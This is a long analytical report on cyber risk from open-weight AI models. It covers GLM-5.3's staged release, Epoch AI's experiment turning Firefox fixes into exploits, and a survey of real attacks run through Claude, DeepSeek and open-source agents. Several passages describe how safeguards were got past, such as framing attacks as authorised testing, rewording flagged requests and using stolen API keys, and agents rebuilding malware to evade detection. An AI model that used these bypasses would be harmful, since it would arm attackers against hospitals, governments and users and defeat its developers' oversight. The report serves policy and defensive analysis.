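Two weeks also gives other people little time to change their defences. Thinking Machines proposes moving from monitored access to hosted fine-tuning and eventually to published weights, taking each step only if there is evidence that the last one went well. It adds that the steps have to be quick enough for defenders to learn from models that aren't yet out of date. A developer has to leave the release date open if test results are to decide it, but Z.ai announced the length of its delay on the same day as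 the model, before its partners had finished testing.

The delay caused users little inconvenience. Most could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's service before the weights came out, though anyone who needed a private copy had to wait. Z.ai's shares fell 3.6% on the day of the announcement, but no evidence links the fall to the delay.

### Judging a model by what others can make of it

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, turned these precautions into general guidance in a framework by Tse and colleagues. Its central rule is that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a skilled, well-funded outsider could make it do through fine-tuning. The provider of a closed model may instead judge the service as customers will use it, with filters and monitoring in place. An open-weight model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than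 a closed one.

The framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for altered versions, and the developer may publish the model. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for instance by giving access only to vetted researchers, and in the red zone it should suspend publication. The decision depends on how people will use the model, who might misuse it, what its worst version can do, and how well society could withstand the harm.

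Advocates of more open models could object that this rule would stop useful releases, because nearly any strong model becomes dangerous if the imagined outsider has unlimited money. Taken literally, the rule would have required Z.ai to judge GLM-5.2 in June as if it were already at least as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. If Z.ai had held GLM-5.2 back for that reason, Hugging Face would have had to investigate its break-in with a weaker model or with closed models that refused to help.

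The framework partly addresses this. It applies to models near the frontier and calls for only lighter measures for models well below it. It also has developers compare a model with what is already available and count the help it gives defenders. Judging a model by its worst version doesn't amount to a ban, since Inkling and gpt-oss were both released after worst-case tests.

But the framework leaves open two choices that can decide the outcome. One is the imagined outsider's budget. An intelligence agency able to repeat Z.ai's training could probably get a strong hacking model in other ways, so GLM-5.2 may add little for it. A criminal gang has fewer alternatives and would gain more, even from a version in which only the refusals had been changed. A test that assumes only the richest attacker could miss the people the release helps most. Developers could report results for several budgets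 and estimate how likely it is that someone would share the modified model.

The other choice is what to compare the model with. GLM-5.3 added little compared with Mythos Preview, but a great deal compared with the open-weight models of August. Since the purpose is to estimate what attackers gain, the right comparison is with what they can obtain, which includes closed models only to the extent that their safeguards fail. An easy jailbreak in Grok or Gemini therefore makes the next open-weight release look less harmful, and better safeguards on closed models make it look more harmful.

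Comparing each model only with the previous one can make every release look like a small step, even though the steps add up. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time, but they set no numerical limit on the total increase and leave the overall decision to the developer's judgement. They present the GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice, in a document that Z.ai helped to write. The framework would be more convincing as a check on developers if they stated what test result would have kept GLM-5.3's weights private.

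## The race between fixing a flaw and exploiting it

A model that finds a flaw in a web browser is as useful to a criminal as to the browser's maker, so users' safety depends on whether the repair or the exploit reaches them first. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed how close this race can be by having GLM-5.3 build working attacks on Firefox from fixes that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had published but not yet delivered to users.

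### What each side has to do

Defenders can look for flaws first, because a software company can run a model over new code before releasing it, when nobody can attack it yet. Defenders also control the systems under attack, so they can rewrite a program, switch off a service or watch a network for strange behaviour. But an attacker needs only one serious flaw that they missed. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) acknowledges that the industry had long thought it unrealistic to eliminate exploits. The industry instead tried to make them so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could afford them, and even those attackers would hesitate to waste one.

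A shortage of skill made exploits expensive and attackers slow. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of attacks on flaws that already have a fix, gives some examples. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. A public exploit for a serious Citrix flaw took about two weeks to appear in 2023. In 2020 the security firm Mandiant analysed 25 already-patched flaws and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit. When attackers were that slow, defenders could tolerate a patch gap of a few weeks.

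Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers who develop an exploit quickly still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. A criminal with a working attack on Firefox, for instance, has to get people to open a particular web page.

### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a security fix appears in the source code before it is released to users. Mozilla describes the fix as an ordinary improvement to avoid drawing attention to the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) asked whether an open-weight model could recognise such fixes and build an attack before the fixes reached users.

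*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI designed to resemble an attack by an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and all information public by the day that version was released. It told the model to look for fixes that had not reached the stable version, then gave it no further help. The model had to work out which changes concerned security, choose which flaws to use, and produce a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The visitor only had to open the page. A real attacker could use this method to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

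GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest success took about 12 hours. Computing power cost about $1,000 per version. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic offline environment. A criminal starting from nothing would have to do some of that work, so $1,000 is a better estimate of the cost of a second attack than of a first.

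The published fixes alone were not enough for GLM-5.3 to get through the several layers of protection in the most recent versions of Firefox. It also had to exploit a separate, unpublished flaw. Cornelißen reports that the model rediscovered this flaw on its own in every attempt. Epoch AI told Mozilla about the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make later attacks of this kind harder.

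More than one of the six successes relied on the same hidden flaw, so they are not independent results. Mozilla might have prevented several of them by finding that flaw earlier, and it could have downloaded GLM-5.3 to look for it. The experiment is therefore evidence that an open-weight model can both learn from a software maker's fixes and find flaws the maker has missed.

None of the providers' safeguards stopped the work, including Z.ai's own. Epoch AI had described the task as a security exercise, but an attacker could do the same.

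Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks against Google Chrome, but they failed. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due a few days later, might be such a model. The failure does show that the $1,000 price for Firefox doesn't hold for every browser.

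Ament and colleagues make no claim about how open-weight models will affect the overall balance between attack and defence. Their experiment could not settle that because it didn't count the flaws that defenders might remove with the same model. Defence also affects attack, because a burst of public repairs temporarily gives attackers more to study.

Keeping source code private makes it harder for attackers to turn a patch into an exploit but does not prevent it. Microsoft distributes Windows as compiled programs. Xiao and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview the compiled versions from before and after a patch, and the model built eight exploits at an average cost of about $2,000. Epoch AI has not tested whether open-weight models can do the same.

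### How long users stay exposed

A simple subtraction gives the time during which an attacker has a working exploit and a particular user has no fix:

days exposed = days until release + days until installation − days to build the exploit

If users can install a fix before an attacker has a working exploit, the exposure is zero. But suppose a company issues updates every week and a fix becomes public just after one of them, so users must wait seven days for the next. An attacker who starts at once and needs 12 to 48 hours, as in Epoch AI's experiment, will have an exploit 5 to 6.5 days before anyone can install the fix.

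| Case | Days until release | Days until installation | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly updates | 7 | 0 | 5–6.5 |
| Weekly updates, but the company skips one | 14 | 0 | 12–13.5 |
| Daily updates | 1 | 0 | 0–0.5 |
| Fix kept private until release, user updates at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fix kept private until release, user updates on day 11 | 0 | 11 | 9–10.5 |
| Fix kept private until release, device updated after six months | 0 | 182 | 180–181.5 |

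Mozilla has already greatly shortened the first wait. The median wait was 19 days for the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied in two Firefox versions from early 2026. In May, *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* (Meehan, 2026) announced a weekly schedule for small updates and noted that finished fixes had sometimes waited weeks to ship. Mozilla (2026) then halved the interval between major versions to two weeks, starting on 1 September. The trade site it-daily reports that Google planned the same interval for Chrome, and that Microsoft was speeding up releases of its Edge browser and Windows security updates.

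A weekly schedule doesn't guarantee that a fix reaches users within seven days. Meehan explains that Mozilla may skip a scheduled update, and that it tests updates and then releases them in stages. Those steps take time, but without them a faulty update could break the browser for many of Firefox's 200 million users, or put a new flaw on all their computers at once.

Shorter intervals between updates also help less as exploits become quicker to build. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour, although the test used only Firefox's JavaScript engine, not the whole browser. If an attacker could exploit the whole browser as quickly, even daily updates would leave users exposed for up to about 23 hours.

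A company that keeps a fix private until release can remove the first wait entirely, however fast the attacker is. Ament and colleagues recommend this, and they also advise against publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. But a rough description can now be enough to expose a flaw. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), a developer who knew only roughly what an unpublished flaw was about reports that AI agents could find it from that alone, well before the public patch. Projects that discuss a repair among many volunteers will struggle to keep even a rough description from leaking.

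Once a fix is released, anyone can look for the flaw by comparing the new version with the old one. From then on, how long users take to install the fix matters most. Xiao and colleagues use Microsoft's automatic update service for company computers as an example of fairly fast patching. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the machines, and forces a restart only on day 11. Cornelißen reports that Epoch AI was especially worried about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months.

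Fixes take even longer to reach users when many products share the flawed code. Attackers can study a library's fix as soon as the maintainers publish it, but people whose routers use the library have to wait for the manufacturer to include the fix in an update.

### Whether the flaws will run out

If defenders could find nearly all the flaws in a program, they would have few of these races left to win. The Firefox team predicted in April 2026 that defenders would be able to do this, writing that "the defects are finite". Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had earlier found 22 security flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos Preview then found another 271, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

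The team's argument concerns flaws that skilled people could find but automated tools couldn't. An attacker could spend months looking for a single one, while a defender couldn't practically search the whole program that way. If a model makes all such flaws easy to find, an attacker no longer gains much from being patient. The team had also seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, which it took as a sign that better models won't keep uncovering entirely new types.

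Two weeks later, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reported that Mozilla had fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Two of the flaws it described were 15 and 20 years old, which fits the idea that defenders were working through a backlog of old flaws. But the team wrote, "We haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs". In the autumn, GLM-5.3 found the unpublished flaw that it used in Epoch AI's experiment. Either months of searching had missed that flaw, or it was introduced after April and Firefox was still acquiring serious flaws.

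A program has a finite number of flaws at any moment, but programmers keep adding more. Suppose they add 20 a month, and defenders find and fix 10% of the total each month. The total settles at 200, where defenders fix 20 flaws a month, as many as programmers add. If a better AI model helped defenders find and fix 20% a month, the total would fall to 100. If programmers then used AI to write twice as much code of the same quality, they would add 40 flaws a month and the total would return to 200.

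Repairs can also add flaws. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* is a study from the password-manager company 1Password in which Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. The models rarely closed every known way of exploiting a flaw without breaking something. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause new problems or hide a flaw than to fix it. Six difficult cases can't show how often this happens with ordinary bugs, and newer models may do better. But if some accepted patches are incomplete, counting them all as fixes will overstate progress.

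The Firefox team recognised part of this problem in a footnote, warning that AI could help produce programs too complicated for people to understand. The team plans to scan changes as programmers submit them. In the example with 20 new flaws a month, catching half of them before release would halve the eventual number of flaws, even if nobody got better at finding the old ones.

Researchers had found several ways to escape one of Firefox's protective barriers using the same general technique. Instead of fixing these one by one, Mozilla changed the browser's design so that the technique no longer worked. When its staff later read the records of their AI searches, they saw that the models had tried the technique many times and failed. Xiao and colleagues similarly recommend programming languages such as Rust, which prevent a common class of memory errors. Mozilla uses Rust, but says it can't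 stop everything to rewrite decades of older code.

*Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (Tucker, 2026) quotes security professionals outside Mozilla as saying of this work, "We're going to be doing this forever." After a series of critical disclosures in October, including the PHP2Shell flaws, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the steep rise in known vulnerabilities would take a long time to level off.

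We can't tell from that rise which side is winning, because disclosures would increase whether defenders were clearing out old flaws or programmers were adding new ones faster. Mozilla could test its prediction by running the same model with the same budget on each new version of Firefox. If flaws are running out, the number of serious ones the model finds should keep falling, and switching to a newer model should raise that number only briefly, if at all.

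### Who can keep up

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, expects defenders to gain more from AI than attackers, because defenders are far more numerous, have far more processors, and can check the software they control before releasing it. They also have a stronger reason to change, because they are already losing. A skilled, well-funded team of attackers can get into any organisation it wants by traditional methods, so AI adds less to what it can do. Saxe also notes that models had been good at deceiving people for several years without causing a crisis. Saxe wrote this on 1 July, only two weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.2, so the absence of a crisis up to then is weak evidence about stronger open-weight models.

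The claim about skilled teams can also support the opposite conclusion. If they could already break in anywhere, most organisations were safe mainly because such teams were few and had more valuable targets. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that security has depended on this shortage of labour for more than a decade. If breaking into a small clinic would earn a criminal $5,000 and one attempt in 20 succeeds, an attempt is worth $250 on average. The criminal would lose money by paying a specialist $2,000 per attempt, but would profit from using an AI agent that costs $50 per attempt.

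Zhuo and colleagues therefore expect attacks to spread to small and poorly maintained systems that criminals used to ignore. They don't propose withholding models from everyone, because they think attackers will get them anyway. They want defenders to build attacking agents, confine them to monitored cyber ranges, and use what they learn to train agents that can only defend. Saxe also favours spreading the technology, through both closed and open American models, but places more emphasis on deploying it quickly.

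Another objection to Saxe's optimism is the dual-use gap. As models improve, they increase both the benefit to defenders who can use them and the damage attackers can do to everyone else. These effects don't cancel out, because they fall on different organisations. Google's processors add to defenders' total computing power, but they help a small clinic only through the Google products it uses, and they can't install an update on its X-ray machine.

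Software makers have the most to gain, because they can act on every advantage Saxe lists. Mozilla, for example, owns its code and can send repairs directly to users, and more than 100 people contributed code to its effort. Trusted access also gave some makers extra time. Fasano and colleagues write that defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 arrived. But a project with two volunteers can't make repairs as fast as Mozilla did in April, even with the same model.

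A large company that mainly uses other people's software can't repair Windows, but it can decide how soon to install Microsoft's fixes and limit the damage from a successful exploit. Saxe calls neglected work of this kind "security debt" and wants organisations to use AI to clear it. This debt includes administrators' pages that anyone on the internet can reach, accounts protected only by a password, outdated software, users with more access than they need, and networks with no internal barriers. Most of these problems can be fixed without a model discovering a new flaw, but fixing them requires staff who know which systems they can safely change and managers who will accept some disruption.

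Hospitals and small utilities often lack both the staff and the freedom to change their systems. Xiao and colleagues note that medical devices and industrial control systems may have fixed maintenance periods, software that only the vendor can alter, or guarantees of uninterrupted operation. A hospital that used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw in an infusion pump would still have to wait for the manufacturer to fix it.

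The lag between closed and open-weight models helps these organisations much less than it helps a browser maker. Almost 21 weeks passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and Z.ai's publication of the GLM-5.3 weights. That was enough time for about 20 rounds of repairs on a weekly schedule, but a hospital that updates its machines twice a year might not have installed any. While it waits, the hospital can at least move the pump to a separate network, so that someone who breaks into an office computer can't reach it.

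## What attackers have done with open and closed models so far

Attackers have used both closed and open-weight models in real break-ins. The most damaging cases on public record involved closed models, mainly Anthropic's Claude. Open-weight models appear less often, and in the best-documented of these cases the attacker rented one from its developer instead of running a private copy. But the public record is skewed toward closed models, because their developers can watch for attacks on their own servers and report them, while only the user sees what a private copy does.

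### Attacks run through Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the attackers built a framework around the coding agent Claude Code to split a long attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, and give each to a separate Claude agent. TechNadu's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage* reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into several. People chose the targets and oversaw the most important steps, while AI did 80–90% of the work. That figure can't show how many of the break-ins the group would have managed without Claude.

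Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more harmful cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A suspected Russian state group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with Ukraine, and took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt it until they no longer did. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. After breaking into another software company, an affiliate extracted data belonging to about 200 of the company's customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

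Less experienced people also achieved a lot. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates. One of the group's automated workflows searched network appliances for flaws and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

All these attackers used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, the Claude models below Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found no hacking through the two stronger models, so either their tighter safeguards worked or Anthropic missed the attacks. Monitoring its closed models let Anthropic shut down all the activity it found, but often only after the attackers had stolen something.

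One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic's logs link requests made with a stolen key to the customer who lost it, so they may not identify the thief.

Outsiders discovered some other attacks because the attackers left their servers open to the internet. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an attacker who used Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, to support an operation that scanned millions of targets for one known flaw and confirmed more than 900 successful exploits. CloudSEK, a security company, found the working files of a criminal who ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and two open-source agents against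 cryptocurrency firms.

### Attacks with open-weight models

The fullest account of an attacker using an open-weight model also comes from an exposed server. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered configuration files and session logs from the server, which belonged to a lone operator in Zhuhai, China. The operator used the messaging app Telegram to give orders to Hermes Agent, an open-source agent program that used DeepSeek to decide what to do.

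In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent downloaded a public exploit for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 installations online. The exploit failed because the one vulnerable installation lacked a setting the attack needed. The agent then looked for a more widely used product and chose n8n, a workflow tool with 25,209 installations visible in China. It found three that ran vulnerable versions, but the exploit needed a form that anyone could fill in without logging in, and the agent found no such form. It did not break into any system in the recovered session. The operator separately used conventional methods to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems.

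Unit 42 believes the operator settled on DeepSeek because it had the fewest restrictions. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests, and that it had already disabled an account it linked to the campaign when Unit 42 contacted it. This supports the view that refusals and account bans hinder attackers. But the operator used DeepSeek through the developer's service, and barely used the GLM, Kimi and Qwen models it reached through Alibaba's. The attack therefore didn't depend on published weights, and a closed model with equally weak safeguards would have worked just as well.

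In June 2026 another group combined an open-weight model with software from a company whose models are closed. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), a report from the security company Hunt.io, found that Claude Code ran the commands and kept track of the work while DeepSeek V4-Pro did the reasoning. The group took a Thai government database containing employees' names and national ID numbers, compromised an Afghan government application that held citizens' complaints, and broke into two Taiwanese companies. In other cases, therefore, finding Claude Code on an attacker's machine doesn't prove that a Claude model planned the attack.

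Malware can also call a model while it runs. In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, described LameHug, malware that used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands for searching infected computers and copying documents. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to the Russian group APT28. LameHug reached the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, so again the attackers did not run their own copy. They could also have written such simple commands into the malware themselves. A month later the security firm ESET reported PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but researchers at New York University had built it as a prototype.

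### The attack on Taiwan, where the model is unknown

On 12 August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream reported that AI agents had attacked an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* dates the attack to 1–4 July. The agents started from one government portal, mapped 21 connected systems, guessed the passwords of 85 accounts and took at least 2,564 personnel records. They generated likely passwords from employee identifiers and solved the puzzles that block automated logins. The break-ins relied on weak passwords and badly configured systems rather than a zero-day.

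The attackers organised the agents with Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, which are both open source. Up to eight agents worked at once. TechRadar described these as "eight open-source AI models", but one model can run all of them. *Farming The Mainframe* (Exploring ChatGPT, 2026) points out that nobody outside the operation knows which model that was. Tenable says the operation got round the model's safeguards by describing the attack as authorised security testing. That suggests the model refuses some requests, as both open and closed models do.

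Other details come only from Dream. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that Dream declined to share the recovered data when Reuters asked for it. Taiwan's digital ministry did confirm an attack on government agencies that month, in which hackers combined manual work with AI agents such as OpenClaw. The agents also scanned Taiwan's nuclear safety agency for vulnerabilities, which is less serious than the break-in some headlines implied.

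Tenable found that the Taiwan operator and the one in Zhuhai had similar capabilities despite having no known connection, and attributed this to the free tools both used. If so, the open-source agent programs may have spread the method more than any open-weight model did. Restricting the release of weights wouldn't remove those programs, which also work with closed models.

### PHP2Shell and Black October

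By late October 2026, so many critical flaws had become public that people started calling the month "Black October". The best known was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Together they could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) that researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models.

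Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers had known about part of the problem for much longer. As with Heartbleed, public source code did not ensure that the bug was fixed promptly.

Word of the flaws leaked before the PHP project released its emergency fixes on 21 October. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before they were fixed, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026). *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that such shutdowns were precautions and don't show that anyone had hacked the sites.

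Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell to 17 October, four days before the fixes, and says mass activity began soon after the fixes. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports suspicious requests from nine internet addresses over about two days, the earliest about 16 hours before the patch. OffSeq's decoy servers could not be broken into, so it could count attempts but not successes. By 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation.

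*PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim that attackers had used PHP2Shell to enter a European government agency, because it couldn't confirm how they got in. Unit 42, the company's research team, had said that the attackers apparently used an AI agent to collect password data there within two hours. The article also describes suspected North Korean hackers scanning 216 vulnerable or partly protected machines, though scanning alone doesn't mean they broke in.

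A more serious attack succeeded on 25 October. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports Dream's finding that an attacker, probably linked to China, went after firewalls running an older version of PHP. The attacker found about 19,000 of these devices online, got version information from about 5,000 and chose 240 as targets. By combining PHP2Shell with a Linux kernel flaw, the attacker took full control of 25. Three of those belonged to a network affiliated with the US government, from which the attacker extracted login credentials.

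Open-weight models may have played a part in this attack. Dream found Claude Code on the attacker's machines, along with a hacking tool configured to use DeepSeek and Kimi models. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI had helped write them. But the tool's configuration shows only that the attacker had prepared to use those models, not which model, if any, wrote the exploit or whether the attacker could have done it without them.

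Nobody has shown that open-weight models contributed to the other Black October attacks. Researchers used closed models to find PHP2Shell, and the leak would have caused the same emergency if no company had ever published weights. The episode is weaker evidence about openness than about AI's ability to find old flaws faster than people can organise repairs.

### Lambert's prediction and his partial retreat

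A few weeks before PHP2Shell, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trouble, not a sudden change in the level of risk. His main evidence was the lack of known serious attacks using GLM-5.3 in the month after its release.

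Lambert was answering warnings from April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. Anthropic had written that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos if attackers got the model, and Lambert considered this warning more reasonable. He thought the strongest advocates of restriction had in effect made a testable prediction, and that it would probably prove wrong.

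Black October made Lambert less confident. On 25 October he asked, in a podcast with Florian Brand, whether they had been wrong about open-weight models (Lambert, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*). Five days later he wrote that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it, and that he wasn't a security expert. He conceded that "fine" was too mild a word for people who had not expected turbulence, and that he should have given more credit to those who had warned of instability in measured terms. He still thought the software industry would get through an expensive change in how it works.

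GLM-5.3's quiet first month is weaker evidence than Lambert's argument requires about what would have happened if attackers had gained the same ability in April. By the time Z.ai published the model's weights, the companies in Project Glasswing had had months to fix flaws with Mythos Preview. In April, attackers would have faced software without those fixes. Lambert could reply that this head start doesn't explain everything, because most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known fix in November, yet no disaster of the kind Wiblin described had followed.

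Neither the April warnings nor Lambert's reply gave a threshold for how much damage would prove the warnings right, which makes both hard to test. Lambert allowed for a "clear increase" in incidents, so an ordinary rise wouldn't refute him. Anthropic's word "severe" is just as vague. Lambert drew a better line in his October essay, between technology companies having to work harder to keep people secure and public infrastructure going down.

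### What private copies would hide

How outsiders learned of each attack affects which models appear in the public record:

| Attack | Model | How attackers reached the model | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Claude (closed) | Anthropic's service | Anthropic reported it |
| LameHug, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder (open-weight) | Hugging Face's service | Analysts examined the malware |
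| Russian spies, ShinyHunters affiliates and others, 2025–26 | Claude (closed) | Anthropic's service, sometimes with stolen keys | Anthropic reported them |
| Zhuhai operator, 2026 | DeepSeek (open-weight) | DeepSeek's service | The agent exposed the operator's files |
| Thai and Afghan governments, June 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | Not established | The attackers exposed their files |
| Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Dream recovered the agents' files |
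| Firewalls, October 2026 | DeepSeek and Kimi configured, Claude Code installed | Not established | Dream recovered the attacker's files |

Investigators did not show in any of these cases that an attacker had run GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 privately. This may be because few attackers do so, or because such attacks are hard to recognise.

Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with private copies of open ones. The closed models' developers detect and report 30 of the first group, and attackers' carelessness exposes five more in that group and five in the other. The public would then know of 35 attacks with closed models and five with open ones, although the two kinds were equally common. The true proportions aren't known, but as long as developers report what they find, publicly known cases will overstate the share of attacks that use closed models.

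Developers don't see everything either. OpenAI recognised that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face only after exchanging information with the company. Developers also publish selectively. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable ones it found, not typical misuse. Counting the incidents in such reports therefore can't establish how often criminals use Claude, let alone closed models in general.

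Exposed servers give a fairer comparison, because an attacker's files can reveal the use of an open model as easily as a closed one. The servers in Zhuhai and in the DFIR Report, Hunt.io and CloudSEK cases contained a mix of open and closed tools, which is some evidence that attackers haven't abandoned closed products for private copies of open models. But attackers who leave their files open to the internet are probably less careful than average, and the most careful attackers have the most reason to use private copies.

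Evidence of attacks also tends to become public weeks or months later. In September 2026, Anthropic published cases dating back to December 2025. The attack on Taiwan took four days in early July and became public almost six weeks later. By early December, GLM-5.3's weights had been out for only about 14 weeks, so a spy who used the model in its first month could easily still be undetected. Attackers can also hold stolen passwords for months before using them.

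New evidence could still favour one side. The warnings would be stronger if seized computers repeatedly held private copies of GLM-5.3 that had carried out attacks closed models refused to help with. Evidence from those computers could also test Saxe's claim about logging. Another year of finding mainly closed or rented models would weaken the warnings. Some companies already sell access to open models with their refusals removed, as the links to Lambert and Brand's podcast show. If criminals moved to those services, it would show that they value unrestricted models, but it would also leave records with the hosts.

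Researchers could also track successful attacks on small clinics, schools and town governments, which Zhuo and colleagues expect to suffer most as attacks get cheaper. A rise well above the earlier trend after August 2026 would count against Lambert's view if investigators could trace much of it to open-weight models. Otherwise, the rise would be hard to interpret, because attackers also got better closed models during those months.

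## Whether withholding weights keeps the capability from attackers

If someone else will soon publish an equally capable model, a developer that keeps its own model's weights private only delays attackers. How long the delay lasts depends on when that other model comes out and on what attackers can already get. The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with the time and on how many of them also have to wait for a model that capable.

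### Marginal risk, step by step

A model that could help a gang break into a clinic adds nothing to the danger if the gang could manage just as well without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed judging an open release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a world that already contains other models and tools. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. For GLM-5.3 and a gang that extorts money from small clinics, they might go like this:

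1. Specify the threat. The gang, which has moderate skills, wants to get into a clinic's outdated server and lock its records.
2. Estimate the risk without the release. The gang can already use GLM-5.2, published exploits, and closed models that it talks into helping.
3. List the existing defences, such as the clinic's updates and backups.
4. Find evidence of what the release adds. In Anthropic's tests on 100 open-source tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% and GLM-5.2 in none.
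5. Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against. It is hard for this clinic, which installs updates twice a year.
6. State the uncertainties. Nobody has measured how much more a real gang achieves with GLM-5.3.

The safeguards on closed models may stop very little. A hacker described in Uren's newsletter broke into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 of the hacker's sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and carried on.

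The first step can also change the answer, since a spy agency has more alternatives than a gang. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers often describe their hypothetical attacker too vaguely, and suggests specifying the attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk of open models was low in some cases, but judged that there was too little research to assess it for cyberattacks. Their findings applied to the models and evidence of that time, though people sometimes cite the paper as clearing open models in general. By August 2026 an open-weight model could build complete exploits, which its predecessors had failed to do in the same tests. The baseline for measuring marginal risk has also risen. A model equal to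 GLM-5.3 would have added a great deal to attackers' abilities in June 2026 but would add little in December, because they can now download GLM-5.3 itself.

### What one developer's restraint buys

Suppose one lab could publish a model's weights in month 5, and a rival will publish an equally capable model in month 7. If the first lab holds back, attackers wait two months longer than they otherwise would:

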